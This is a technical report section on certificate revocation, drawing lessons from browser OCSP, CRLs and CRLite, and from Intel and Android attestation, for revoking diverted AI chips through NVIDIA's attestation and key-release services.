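Even a revocation list with every required signature has no effect until a checker obtains a current copy and acts on it. The web has the longest experience with this step. Since about 2011, browser makers, researchers and certificate authorities (which issue website certificates) have argued over how browsers should learn about revocations, and several research groups have measured what happens in practice. Much of what they learned applies to AI chips, with the large difference that the holder of a diverted chip, unlike a browser's user, does not want the check to work.

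A website's certificate ties a public key to a domain name. A thief who has copied the site's private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, unless browsers detect that the issuing authority has revoked it.

### Why browsers accepted certificates without an answer

For years nearly every website certificate carried the address of the issuing authority's revocation list (CRL), its OCSP server, or both. To check whether a certificate had been revoked, a browser contacted that address before showing the page. It was hard to decide whether a browser that got no response should refuse the certificate (hard-fail) or accept it (soft-fail).

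In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on his blog ImperialViolet, Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, explained why browsers chose soft-fail. One of his examples is the login page of a public Wi-Fi network. The page is encrypted, so the browser tries to check its certificate, but the network blocks all other traffic until the guest logs in. A hard-fail browser would refuse to load the login page, and the guest could never get online.

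Langley also worried about depending on a single server. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), he imagined Verisign, then a leading authority, corrupting its revocation database and taking six hours to rebuild it. With hard-fail, large parts of the encrypted web would stop working until it finished. In ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), he added that attackers would notice this weakness, since anyone who could knock out one OCSP server could take down a great many websites, and it was unclear whether the authorities could afford to defend themselves.

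Google had tried hard-fail on a small scale in Chrome, for sites using HSTS, a setting that tells browsers to accept only encrypted connections. Langley (2011), in *Revocation check failures for HSTS sites*, announced that Chrome 12 would stop applying hard-fail to these sites. Several Google services had adopted HSTS or were considering it, and he called it unacceptable that "a failure of our CA's servers brings down those services".

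Online checks were also slow. In 2012, Langley put the median successful OCSP check at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second. One measurement from 2016 found a median of 20 milliseconds, after most authorities had put their servers behind content delivery networks, which keep copies of data close to users. This weakened the objection about speed, but the objection about outages remained.

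### How an attacker defeats a soft-fail check

For his 2011 post, Langley wrote a proxy, a program that relays a browser's traffic. It passed encrypted connections through and returned an error to everything else, including every revocation check. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari opened their test sites without warning. Firefox 3.6 on Windows dropped the mark it gave to certificates with stricter identity vetting. Chrome showed a small warning that he expected many people to ignore.

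Langley compared the soft-fail check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because it can fail during an attack. To use a stolen certificate against someone, an attacker must first intercept that person's traffic to the site. An attacker who runs a fake Wi-Fi access point, or a government that controls the cables into a country, can block the revocation check too. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate.

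An attacker close to the website can't block users' revocation checks, because those checks travel by another route. In 2011 Langley thought revocation would work against such an attacker, since each user would receive a definite "revoked". By 2014 he thought it failed there too, because the attacker could attach an OCSP response saved from before the revocation, which would stay valid for days. An attacker who controls a site's traffic can also pass a certificate authority's ownership test and get a new certificate, then go to another authority when the real owner has that one revoked.

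Kirk Hall, who spoke for the certificate industry, disagreed. He asked browser makers to turn soft-fail checking back on, because even if 10 percent of queries got no timely answer, users would be warned in the other 90 percent of cases. Markham (2017), in *Certificate lifetimes*, replied on Mozilla's behalf with Langley's seat-belt analogy. Hall's argument works when answers go missing by chance, as they do for a hotel guest, but during an attack the attacker chooses which answers go missing. Hall still has a point about careless attackers, who may never think to block the check.

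Langley, in ImperialViolet (2014), paraphrased another critic's argument that a user might have downloaded a revocation list naming the stolen certificate before the attack. That copy protects the user only if they downloaded it after the revocation and it is still valid at the time of the attack. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) note in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* that 95 percent of lists expired in under a day, so this protection would usually be brief.

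Langley allowed one exception, and it is the useful one for chips. Someone who emails a malicious program signed with a stolen key usually can't interfere with the victim's connection to the certificate authority, so the check gets through. In that case a soft-fail check is worth having.

### What hard-fail would have cost

Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, warned in *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters* that under hard-fail "an OCSP outage would be an Internet outage". Liu and colleagues were less pessimistic and thought hard-fail would tell users about a real risk and put pressure on authorities with unreliable servers. They also pointed out that authorities can keep copies of lists and answers on content delivery networks, so a single broken machine need not make them unavailable.

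Chung, Lok and colleagues, in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (2018), measured how unreliable the servers were. From 25 April to 4 September 2018, they sent hourly requests for each of 14,634 certificates to 536 OCSP servers, from machines in Oregon, Virginia, São Paulo, Paris, Sydney and Seoul. On average, 1.7 percent of requests failed. Two servers never answered any of the six machines, and 211 had at least one outage visible from at least one location. The worst failure, at the authority Comodo, lasted two hours and left about 163,000 popular domains without an answer, roughly a quarter of those tested. It was visible only from Oregon, Sydney and Seoul. Logs from two locations of Akamai, a content delivery network, showed no failures over about 60 hours, though Akamai's servers contacted only some 20 OCSP servers in that time.

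A failure rate of 1.7 percent is too high when it applies to every page that billions of people open. Any system that refuses service after one missed answer has to account for these failures, which are rare enough that a checker should retry.

Stapling was an attempted compromise in which the website fetches an OCSP answer every few days and sends it with its certificate, so the browser needs no other connection. This resembles the passport model of chip attestation. Ordinary stapling is optional, so a thief can leave the answer out. A "Must-Staple" mark on a certificate means the browser should reject it unless a valid answer is attached. This is a form of hard-fail, but a short outage at the authority does no harm as long as the website still holds a valid answer.

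Chung and colleagues found the Must-Staple mark in only 29,709 of about 113 million valid certificates, and 97 percent of the marked certificates came from Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates. Firefox was the only major browser that honoured the mark, and its iOS version did not. Neither Apache nor Nginx, the two web servers they tested, handled stapling correctly in all cases. In *Feature request*, a discussion thread about Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, a reply from the project's side said Must-Staple was not on the roadmap because user metrics showed it was "not quite ready for prime time". Another participant asked whether those metrics were public.

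### Owners who did not revoke and browsers that did not check

On the web, the owner of a certificate normally requests its revocation, and the owner has the most to lose from a leaked key. Heartbleed showed how many owners requested revocation when their keys might have leaked. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that many web servers use, and it let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, possibly including its private key, without leaving a trace. In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues treated the flaw's disclosure on 7 April 2014 as a natural experiment, because it gave every affected owner the same reason to act on the same day.

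They had to identify the servers that had been vulnerable, including those since repaired. Their test looked for a combination of optional features that only OpenSSL offers, and it recognised 98 percent of a set of servers that another team had confirmed as vulnerable two days after the announcement. Among the million most popular sites, they found 107,712 certificates whose keys might have leaked. Three weeks after the announcement, the owners had replaced 27 percent of these certificates and revoked fewer than 13 percent.

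The authorities' systems were fast enough, since 95 percent of authorities had signed a fresh list within the previous day. Revocations fell each weekend, which suggests that the delay came from people. Owners who replaced certificates because of Heartbleed left 60 percent of the old ones unrevoked, and 4 percent of the replacements used the same, possibly stolen, key.

Certificate authorities also sometimes hesitate to revoke. In early 2020 Let's Encrypt announced that it would revoke more than 3 million certificates because of a bug in its checks, but in the end it revoked 1.7 million. A customer of another authority, DigiCert, later went to court to delay a revocation.

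Liu and colleagues extracted about 5 million valid website certificates from 74 roughly weekly scans of every IPv4 address, made between October 2013 and March 2015. Each day from October 2014, they downloaded the 2,800 revocation lists that these certificates pointed to. Over 8 percent of the unexpired certificates had been revoked, mostly because of Heartbleed, but the share was below 1 percent among certificates that servers were still presenting to visitors.

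They then tested whether browsers would notice a revocation. They installed their own root certificate on test machines and ran 244 combinations of certificate chains, revocation methods and server failures on 30 pairings of browser and operating system. No browser passed every test. Only Internet Explorer 11 refused a site's own certificate outright when its status was unavailable, and it still accepted missing information about some certificates higher in the chain. No browser on phones checked revocation status. The stock Android browser and Chrome on Android requested a stapled answer but ignored it, even when the answer was "revoked".

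According to Liu and colleagues, website administrators feel no need to revoke certificates because browsers rarely check for revocation, and browser makers feel no need to add checks because administrators rarely revoke.

### Lists that the browser maker pushes

Chrome's developers moved away from online checks in 2012. Google began collecting revocations and sending them to every copy of Chrome through the browser's update mechanism, in a file called a CRLSet. An attacker can still block these updates, but must do so continuously from the moment of revocation, whereas an online check needs to be blocked only during the attack.

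But the file covered few revocations. Liu and colleagues report that Google capped it at 250 kilobytes, and they found that it contained only 41,105 of the 11.5 million revocations on the lists they had collected, or under 0.4 percent. Most of those 41,105 appeared in the file within a day, but Google also dropped entries early, a median of 187 days before the revoked certificate expired.

Langley's defence was that most revocations are administrative and put nobody in danger, as when a company changes its name or replaces a server and revokes the old certificate. Google meant to push only the important ones. But authorities seldom recorded their reasons, and even after Heartbleed, Zhang and colleagues found "key compromise" on only about 1 percent of entries. The low coverage figure therefore overstates the danger to Chrome's users, but nobody can say by how much.

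Mozilla's answer, CRLite, removes the trade-off between size and coverage. It uses Bloom filters, which are compact tables that can answer whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter never misses a member, but now and then it wrongly reports a non-member as belonging. CRLite corrects those errors with more filters:

1. The first filter holds all revoked certificates. Testing every valid certificate against it shows which ones it flags by mistake.
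2. The second filter holds those mistakes. It will in turn catch a few truly revoked certificates.
3. The third filter holds those few, and so on, with far fewer entries every couple of steps, until no errors remain.

The browser checks a certificate against each filter in order until one does not contain it, and that filter's position shows whether the certificate is revoked. The method needs a complete list of certificates, both valid and revoked, and public certificate logs provide one. Mozilla turned on CRLite for desktop Firefox in 2025, so the browser stores the status of practically every public website certificate and checks them without contacting a server. Chrome still relies on its shorter pushed list.

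### The end of OCSP and the move to short certificates

Most supporters of the online query have meanwhile abandoned it. In August 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on rules for web certificates, voted to stop requiring authorities to run OCSP servers, according to the 2025 blog post *How's Mozilla CRLite going now*. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* set out a timetable for closing its own service, and Aas (2025) reported in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that the service shut down on 6 August 2025. Earlier that year it had handled about 340 billion requests a month. Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only in CRLs, which browser makers can collect and repackage.

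Aas gives privacy as the main reason, because a government could compel the authority to record who asked about which site. Let's Encrypt dropped Must-Staple at the same time, since few browsers had supported it and popular web servers still implemented stapling in ways that risked downtime.

The change was harder for software other than browsers. A query service is awkward to stop once other people's software depends on it. Let's Encrypt warned people who use its certificates for private network connections to make sure their programs could handle a certificate with no OCSP address. Google's certificate authority postponed its removal of OCSP to 1 May 2026 because some users had asked for more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

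The other change is to make certificates expire sooner. Langley argued in 2011 that they should last only a few days, which would make revocation unnecessary because the authority could "just stop renewing" a certificate. The site would keep its key and automatically download a new certificate periodically. A six-hour outage at the authority would then harm nobody, because every site would still hold a certificate that is good for days.

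The industry has moved a long way towards this. Under a schedule that the CA/Browser Forum adopted in 2025, the maximum certificate lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt is ahead of the schedule, with 45-day certificates available from May 2026, according to de Wet's *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP*. It also offers a certificate that lasts about six days. If no browser checks for revocation, a thief who steals a site's key just after a renewal can use it for 398 days under the old limit and 47 under the 2029 limit.

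### How stale a check can be

Staleness is the longest time for which a checker can go on accepting a certificate after its issuer has decided to revoke it. It has three parts:

*staleness = publication delay + cache lifetime + interval between checks*

The publication delay is the longest wait between the issuer's decision to revoke and the first list that shows it. The cache lifetime is how long a checker may keep using a stored answer. The interval between checks is the time between one lookup and the next.

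For example, a manufacturer might publish a revocation list once a day, a data center might keep answers for 7 days, and a machine might check its chips only when it reboots, every 60 days.

| Day | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The manufacturer revokes a chip's certificate minutes after publishing the day's list |
| 1 | Just before the next list appears, the data center's cache fetches the old answer, "good", and keeps it for 7 days |
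| 8 | Just before the stored answer expires, the machine reboots, checks, and reads "good" |
| 68 | The machine reboots again, and the check returns "revoked" |

The worst case is 1 + 7 + 60 = 68 days. If the timing of each event is random, the average is about half that, 34 days. The full 7 days count only because other machines keep the shared cache filled. If a machine had only its own cache, the answer from its previous reboot would have expired long before the next one, and the worst case would be 61 days.

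Shortening the longest delay helps most. Hourly publication would save less than a day, whereas a daily check would cut the total from 68 days to 9. Cache lifetimes can also be very long. Chung and colleagues found 11 OCSP servers whose answers were valid for more than a month, and one whose answers were valid for 1,251 days. Replacing the example's 7-day cache lifetime with 1,251 days raises the worst case to 1,312 days, more than three and a half years.

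Nobody sets the cache lifetime to zero, because cached answers let checkers keep working during an outage. A hard-fail checker that refreshes a 7-day answer every day can get through an outage of about six days without refusing anyone. Each extra day of cache lifetime adds about a day of outage tolerance but also lets answers get a day staler.

The formula gives an upper limit only if the checker eventually refuses when it gets no answer. With soft-fail, someone who can block the check can keep the checker relying on stale information for as long as they like. The formula also leaves out the time the issuer takes to decide to revoke. After Heartbleed, that delay was weeks or more for most owners. For diverted chips it could be much longer, which would make 68 days modest by comparison. Seventeen months after NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed, the US government had still not named a single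 diverted chip.

### Which lessons carry over to chips

The most important question for chips is the one Langley asked about attackers, which is who controls the connection that the check uses. On the web, an attacker usually has to break into the user's network, but the holder of a diverted chip controls the machine, the network cable and the clock. A check that runs on that machine and passes when it gets no answer is worthless, because the holder can unplug the cable. Pushed lists do not help either. An attacker who does not own the victim's computer would find it hard to block Chrome's updates for months, but the computer's owner can do it easily.

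Even a soft-fail check does some good when it is run by someone other than the chip's holder, such as a marketplace that rents out the chip or a customer about to send it data, because the holder can't normally interfere with that party's connection to the manufacturer. The same is true in Langley's case of the emailed program. The outside party should fetch the revocation status itself, because the holder could supply an old answer that is still valid, just as a thief could with a stapled one.

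Hard-fail looks more practical for chips than it did for browsers. Data centers have steady connections and staff, and they don't have to get past hotel Wi-Fi login pages. A scheduler that gets no answer can try again before it starts a job that will run for days. But the supply is far more concentrated. Comodo's outage affected about a quarter of the popular domains tested, while an outage at NVIDIA could affect most of the world's AI accelerators at once. This concentration would also give an attacker a single target. A signed list that stays valid for a week would let checks continue through most accidental outages.

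The size of the revocation list, which gave browser makers so much trouble, should not be a problem for chips, since there are millions of them compared with hundreds of millions of web certificates. Liu and colleagues found that a revocation entry takes 38 bytes on average. If a manufacturer managed to identify all of the roughly 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling to China, the list would come to about 18 megabytes, which a server could download in seconds. Authorities can drop a revoked web certificate from the list once it expires, but chip certificates last for years, so a chip manufacturer's list would mostly grow.

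Chip verifiers need to handle reason codes more carefully than the web did. In 2015, Google included a revocation in its pushed list only if the entry had no reason code, or one that meant "unspecified" or a compromised key. This excluded revocations marked "certificate hold" or "privilege withdrawn", the standard code closest to diversion. If someone concerned only with stolen keys copied such a filter into a chip verifier, it would silently discard every revocation for diversion.

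Short certificate lifetimes are the web's most successful remedy and the hardest to copy directly for chips. They work because site owners want their certificates to stay valid and software renews them automatically. A manufacturer certifies a chip once, in the factory, and the chip may then sit in a box for months. To get the same effect, the manufacturer would have to add something renewable, such as an expiring licence. The checker would also need a clock that the chip's holder cannot turn back.

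The standoff that Liu and colleagues described would probably be worse for chips, because on the web the owner of a stolen key at least wants the revocation to take effect. A handful of browser makers, rather than website owners or users, broke the web's standoff by building pushed lists into software that people already used and turning them on by default. For chips, the nearest equivalents are the verification services that the manufacturers run.

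## Attestation verifiers and key-release services

NVIDIA runs three online services for checking its data-center GPUs. The OCSP service answers queries about a certificate's status. The reference service supplies the measurements that genuine firmware and drivers should produce. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) uses both to run the whole check for a customer. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the OCSP service opened in July 2023 for the H100, and in August 2024 NVIDIA extended it to NVSwitch, the chip that connects GPUs to each other. NVIDIA could therefore publish the revocation of a diverted H100 without building anything new.

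NVIDIA built these services for confidential computing, a mode in which the GPU and a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor hide a customer's data and models from the server's owner. The verification tools check reports from GPUs in that mode. A GPU running outside it doesn't need to pass verification, so its revocation status isn't checked.

### One check, step by step

A hospital that rents an H100 may want proof that the chip is genuine before sending it any records. The hospital's software generates a random 32-byte nonce and passes it to the GPU's driver, which returns a signed report of the chip's measurements and a chain of five certificates. The verifier confirms that the nonce and signature are correct and that the chain leads to NVIDIA's root. It also compares a firmware fingerprint in the chip's certificate with the one in the report. What happens inside the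 chip is harder to establish because there is no full public specification, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study of the H100's generation, had to piece the design together from scattered sources.

Next, the verifier checks whether a certificate has been revoked by sending its identifier and a second nonce to NVIDIA's OCSP server, which returns a signed response. The nonce prevents anyone from replaying an old "good" response. The sample response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for 24 hours, although it covers a certificate that signs reference measurements, not a chip's own certificate.

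The verifier then downloads two reference files, one for the installed driver and one for the vBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. NVIDIA signs both files, so each has its own certificate chain, and the verifier checks those chains with the OCSP server too. Finally, it compares the chip's measurements with the values in the files.

Verification produces a token, a signed list of fields. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes the current version, 3.0, in which one field gives the overall result as true or false. For each of the three certificate chains, the token also gives a status (valid, expired, invalid or revoked), the OCSP answer, whether the OCSP nonce matched, and the reason for any revocation. Version 2.0 has only one true-or-false field for each chain, so a customer can't tell a revoked certificate from an expired one. NVIDIA's *Attestation SDK APIs* gives 2.0 as the default for the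 Python toolkit, which NVIDIA has since deprecated in favour of a C++ one.

The token must then satisfy the hospital's own policy. NVIDIA lets customers write this policy in Rego, a language for access rules. If the token fails, the hospital's software should stop before it sends anything.

### The chip's certificate and its software's certificates

The three chains certify different things, and a revocation in each has different effects. A sample token from Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, illustrates this. Trust Authority passes GPU evidence to NRAS and embeds the result in its own token (Intel, 2026). The sample covers Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100's.

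| Certificate | What it vouches for | Who is affected if NVIDIA revokes it | What NVIDIA tells the user to do | Expiry date in Intel's sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip's own | One GPU's identity | That GPU | Stop using the device and get a replacement | 31 December 9999 |
| Driver reference file | Expected measurements for a driver version | Every GPU running that version | Switch to a version that is not revoked | 8 December 2027 |
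| vBIOS reference file | Expected measurements for a firmware version | Every GPU running that version | Switch to a version that is not revoked | 17 October 2027 |

Revoking a certificate helps against diversion only if the certificate is the chip's own. If NVIDIA revoked a driver's certificate, lawful and smuggled GPUs using that driver would both fail attestation, and their holders could fix this by installing another driver. The chip's certificate effectively never expires, so unless someone revokes it, a smuggled GPU can keep proving that it is genuine for as long as it works.

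NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises getting a replacement for a revoked chip, which makes sense if the chip's key may have leaked. But if a chip was revoked for diversion by mistake, an operator who followed this advice would discard a working GPU, when they need NVIDIA to correct its records.

### What a certificate hold means to a verifier

A certificate hold could suit a suspected theft or a batch under investigation, since the manufacturer can lift it. But NVIDIA already uses holds on reference-file certificates to mark early-access drivers and firmware, according to its *Evidence Policy*. Developers testing this software can change a setting to accept it. Otherwise the verifier requires an OCSP status of "good" and treats a hold as a failure. The verifier also fills in a warning field in the token when the reason for a revocation is a certificate hold.

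If NVIDIA put a suspect chip's own certificate on hold, a verifier with default settings should refuse the chip and add a warning. The outcome is less clear if the verifier is set to allow held certificates for early-access software. For the older Python tools, NVIDIA's *Usage* limits this exception to certificates in the reference files, so a suspended chip would still fail. NVIDIA describes the C++ toolkit's setting more broadly, as deciding whether to allow certificate holds. Its explanation mentions only reference files but does not rule out other certificates. If the setting also covers the chip's own certificate, a developer who turned it on to try a new driver would unknowingly accept suspended chips. NVIDIA should settle this before using holds against diversion, ideally with separate settings for chips and software.

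### Where a policy may let a revoked chip pass

Either the verifier or the customer's policy can catch a revoked chip. With NVIDIA's default settings, the verifier should reject it before the policy matters. The NRAS error table lists a code for revoked certificates that comes with an empty result, so the policy has nothing to approve. But the version 3.0 format also allows a token with the status "revoked", and in that case the customer's policy has to check that field.

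The sample policy in NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* checks that the device is a GPU and that the measurements field has a value, but it ignores certificate status and the overall result. If a customer applied a copy of this policy to a token that recorded a revocation, it would approve a revoked chip whose firmware was in order, as a diverted chip's firmware normally is. The measurement check is also weak because, under Rego's rules, a field containing the word "fail" passes, though the toolkit may already have stopped by then.

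Intel Trust Authority leaves a similar gap. According to Intel, it issues a token even when the evidence does not match the customer's policy, unless an error occurs. The token lists the policies that matched and those that did not, and the customer's software must read both lists. A program that checks only that a token arrived with Intel's signature would accept evidence that failed the policy.

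These are mistakes, but a relying party can also accept a revoked chip on purpose. NVIDIA's toolkit has separate return codes for an OCSP status that is not good and for an OCSP server error. Whoever runs the verifier decides whether its software retries after an outage and refuses after a revocation, which is sensible, or ignores either code.

### Remote, local and cached checks

A customer can use NRAS for verification or run a verifier locally. For high-volume or isolated sites, NVIDIA also offers Trust Outpost, an on-premises system that keeps copies of the reference files and OCSP responses.

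| | NRAS | Local verifier | Trust Outpost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who judges the evidence | NVIDIA | The customer's software | The customer's site |
| What it needs online | NRAS | NVIDIA's OCSP and reference services | Fresh copies from NVIDIA, at unspecified intervals |
| If NVIDIA cannot be reached | No valid result | The check ends in an error | Works from stored copies |
| How stale a "good" may be | Up to the age limit the relying party sets for tokens, plus any caching at NRAS | Current with a nonce, up to about a day with caching if the sample is typical | No published limit |

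NRAS and the local verifier both fail hard. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, the tools retry after a network error, then abort and return an error code if it persists. Intel's Trust Authority also issues no token when NRAS is down, and Intel advises customers to build in retries. A customer can still proceed without a token, but only by overriding an error, whereas the old browsers proceeded by default when they got no answer.

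A "local" verifier still depends on NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* explains that the verifier compares measurements on the customer's side but gets the reference files and OCSP responses from NVIDIA's cloud. Intel now offers a local verifier in its own service and notes the same dependence. A data center with no internet connection cannot use either verifier without stored copies of those files and responses.

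A cached answer can't contain a nonce that the verifier generated after the answer was issued. NVIDIA therefore lets customers turn off the nonce check for uses that rely on cached answers, and recommends fetching them over an encrypted connection to reduce the risk of replay. The C++ toolkit's caching client, described in NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*, keeps an answer for the lifetime the customer has set or until the answer's next-update time, whichever comes first. If the 24-hour sample is typical, no cached answer would be more than a day old.

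Isolated sites have to choose between keeping revocation data fresh and operating independently. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers Trust Outpost for these sites but doesn't specify how long its copies remain usable. If Trust Outpost follows the next-update time, an isolated site must bring in new answers every day or lose the ability to attest. If it does not, a chip revoked in January could still pass in June. In *[Feature Request] Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, a developer publicly asks NVIDIA for guidance on refresh intervals and on who should control the cache so that nobody can feed it old data. Control matters because a holder of diverted chips would benefit from a cache that never updates.

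Even with current revocation data, a check shows only whether a GPU is revoked at that moment. If a service attests a GPU only when a virtual machine starts, it can miss a later revocation for as long as the machine runs.

NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 customers would need an API key, a credential tied to an account, to use any of the three services. Intel's guide of June 2026 still describes the key as optional for NRAS, but warns that requests without one may be throttled and have no guaranteed availability. NVIDIA also requires a commercial licence from anyone who builds its attestation software into a paid service. A marketplace that wants to check chips therefore needs some kind of relationship with NVIDIA, which a Chinese marketplace may find hard to get and may not want.

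NVIDIA's terms for research use allow it to collect the GPU's IP address and identity data during attestation. If a chip sold to a company in Singapore began attesting from an address in Guangzhou, investigators would have a lead tied to a specific certificate. This would not prove diversion, because a request can travel through a private network or come from a verifier in another country.

### Handing over a key only after the check

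In the checks described so far, someone has to act on a failure. A key-release service enforces the check itself by giving a decryption key only to machines that pass. This matters most to companies that sell AI models. Such a company may want to let a bank run its model in the bank's own data center without letting the bank copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The sequence in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* runs roughly as follows:

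1. The model provider encrypts the weights and ships them to the customer, but leaves the key with a key broker, the service that releases it.
2. The customer's server starts a protected virtual machine, which asks the broker for the key.
3. The broker's side supplies a fresh nonce. The virtual machine collects evidence about the main processor, the GPU and the software.
4. The broker checks the evidence against reference values, certificate data and the provider's policy.
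5. If everything passes, the broker sends the key over an encrypted channel into the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights in protected memory.

Without the key, the bank's server can't read the large file it holds. The operator can reinstall the driver, replace the verifier on its own machine or block the OCSP server, but it still won't have the key. The broker's owner can refuse access simply by not releasing the key. This makes key release a much stronger enforcement point than a warning in a log.

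Customers who check for leaked keys have little reason to care whether a genuine chip was smuggled. But a model provider already runs the check to protect its weights, and this also helps enforce revocation against diverted chips. NVIDIA's default rule accepts only the status "good", so it rejects a revoked certificate whatever the reason for revocation. Google once had a filter in Chrome that dropped revocations with the code closest to diversion, but NVIDIA's default has no such filter. A provider would therefore turn away diverted chips whose certificates had been revoked, even if it had never thought about export controls.

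This argument depends on the provider keeping the default. If a customer's chips fail the check for a reason that doesn't threaten the weights, the provider loses money by refusing. Nothing in the software prevents it from adding an exception for revocations marked "privilege withdrawn", though that would take a deliberate decision and leave a record that an investigator could ask for.

### How key release can fail to refuse

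The customer's configuration also affects whether the broker withholds keys from revoked chips. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* describes two profiles for its version of the service. The permissive profile, meant for simple setups, allows all key requests, while the restricted profile, meant for production, enforces access rules. A site that went live on the permissive profile would release keys to any chip, including revoked ones.

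NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, written for production setups, lists tests that must end in refusal. They include a modified software image, a GPU outside confidential mode and expired certificate data, but not a chip with a revoked certificate. A site could therefore pass every test without anyone having seen the broker refuse a revoked GPU, and would discover a mistake in its revocation policy only when such a GPU requested keys. The missing test would be easy to add if NVIDIA published a revoked test certificate.

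The broker's location matters just as much. NVIDIA's design for virtual machines stores the keys and the release policy in an on-premises key manager, and Fortanix sells a platform that runs on the customer's own site and keeps keys in a tamper-resistant module (Fortanix, 2025). A bank has good reason to prefer this because its service keeps running if the provider's network fails. But a bank that controls the broker is checking itself, so the provider must be sure that the bank's administrators can't edit the policy or restore an old copy of it.

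Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run key managers. The developer who asked NVIDIA about caching says that these do not accept NRAS tokens as a condition for releasing a key, so each customer has to write a small program to connect them. This is one user's account, but if it holds generally, many separate programmers decide whether a revoked chip is refused a key.

Revocation also cannot take back a key that the broker has already released, because the virtual machine keeps the key in memory. The provider could require a new check every few hours and deliver keys that work only briefly, or encrypt each new version of the model with a new key. Either would turn a one-time check into something like an expiring licence.

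Withholding keys does not stop an operator that can already read the data and model weights it needs. A company that trains its own models on its own data holds its own keys, and a company that downloads an open-weight model needs no key. Many buyers of smuggled chips probably fall into one of these two groups. Withholding keys mainly threatens operators that want to run someone else's closed model or attract customers who insist on confidential computing.

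### What happened when Intel revoked trust in processors

GPU attestation also depends on the computer's main processor. Intel says a GPU alone does not provide complete confidential computing, because the protected virtual machine on the main processor has to establish trust in the GPU and direct its work. Intel also has longer experience than NVIDIA in withdrawing trust from hardware that people already own.

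Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which Intel introduced in 2015, lets a program run in a part of the processor's memory that the rest of the machine can't read. Each processor could prove to outsiders, through Intel's attestation service, that a program was running this way. In 2018 and again in 2020, researchers showed that attestation keys could leak. Intel issued processor updates that gave patched machines new keys, and its service began to label unpatched machines out of date. The labels changed after the flaws became public, often months later, because Intel's updates had to reach owners through computer makers.

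Some services did not act on the problem in time. In 2022, *SGX.Fail* examined two products that relied on SGX. Secret Network, a blockchain that promises private transactions, still admitted machines with a publicly known flaw, and the researchers obtained the master key that protected its users' data. PowerDVD, a program for playing ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs, had to choose between accepting vulnerable computers and turning away paying customers. *SGX.Fail* blamed Intel's long update timelines and the manual work of updating, which it said forced companies to trade off security and usability.

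The honest owners who suffered were those whose computer maker released an update late or never. Their machines looked out of date even though nobody had stolen anything from them, and the owners could not fix this themselves. AI chip makers could cause the same kind of harm if a fix for a revoked firmware version reached lawful operators slowly.

The newer system, which also covers Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), SGX's successor for whole virtual machines, leaves more decisions to the relying party. Intel publishes signed data that classify a processor's state as, for example, up to date, out of date or revoked, and each relying party decides which states to accept. After a flaw becomes public, Intel updates the early edition of these data at once and the default edition usually about six weeks later. A relying party that uses the default edition would keep accepting affected machines until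 then.

Vendors can also decide that an attack is outside what their products are meant to protect against. *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, described an attack that extracted attestation keys from processors with TDX and undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing. Intel's position was that TDX does not cover attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. That exclusion is more serious for diversion than for cloud computing, because the holder of a smuggled server always has physical access to it. If the holder can borrow or forge another machine's identity, revoking the server's own identity will not stop it from passing attestation.

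Intel closed its original attestation service in April 2025. Software that depended on it had to move to the newer system, which some older processors could not use. NVIDIA's chips carry certificates that are valid until the year 9999, but revoking one is effective only while NVIDIA still runs a service to report the revocation.

### What happened when Google revoked Android keys

Android phones have a closer equivalent to a chip's certificate. A phone's secure hardware holds an attestation key with a certificate chain that leads to Google, and apps can use the key to check whether the phone runs approved software. People use leaked keys to make altered phones appear unmodified.

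Google publishes a list of revoked attestation certificates. Each entry has a serial number, a status of "revoked" or "suspended" and usually a reason, such as a compromised key or a software flaw. No reason code covers a stolen or smuggled phone, and the entries do not include the date of revocation. To find out how fast Google acted on a particular key leak, an outsider would need to have saved copies of the list over time and to know when the leak began.

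Relying services do act on the revocation list, mainly because most of them don't have to check it themselves. Banking apps and games usually ask Google's Play Integrity service for a verdict on a phone, and Google checks the list for them. An app that verifies certificate chains itself must download the list and check every certificate against it. If its developer forgets this step, the app will accept revoked keys without any error. As with Chrome's pushed lists, the check became common when one company built it into a service that others already used. NRAS could provide the same check for GPUs.

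The wrongful effects come from keys that many phones share. Android's compatibility rules require manufacturers to put the same attestation key into a large number of phones, so that apps can't use the key to track one phone. The rules suggest a single key for a model until the manufacturer has made at least 100,000 units, and after that a different key for each 100,000. If the key leaks from one phone and Google revokes it, every other owner in the batch also loses a valid hardware identity, and can't get it back by resetting the phone. Google's list gives the serial numbers of certificates but not how many phones each one covers, so outsiders cannot count the owners affected.

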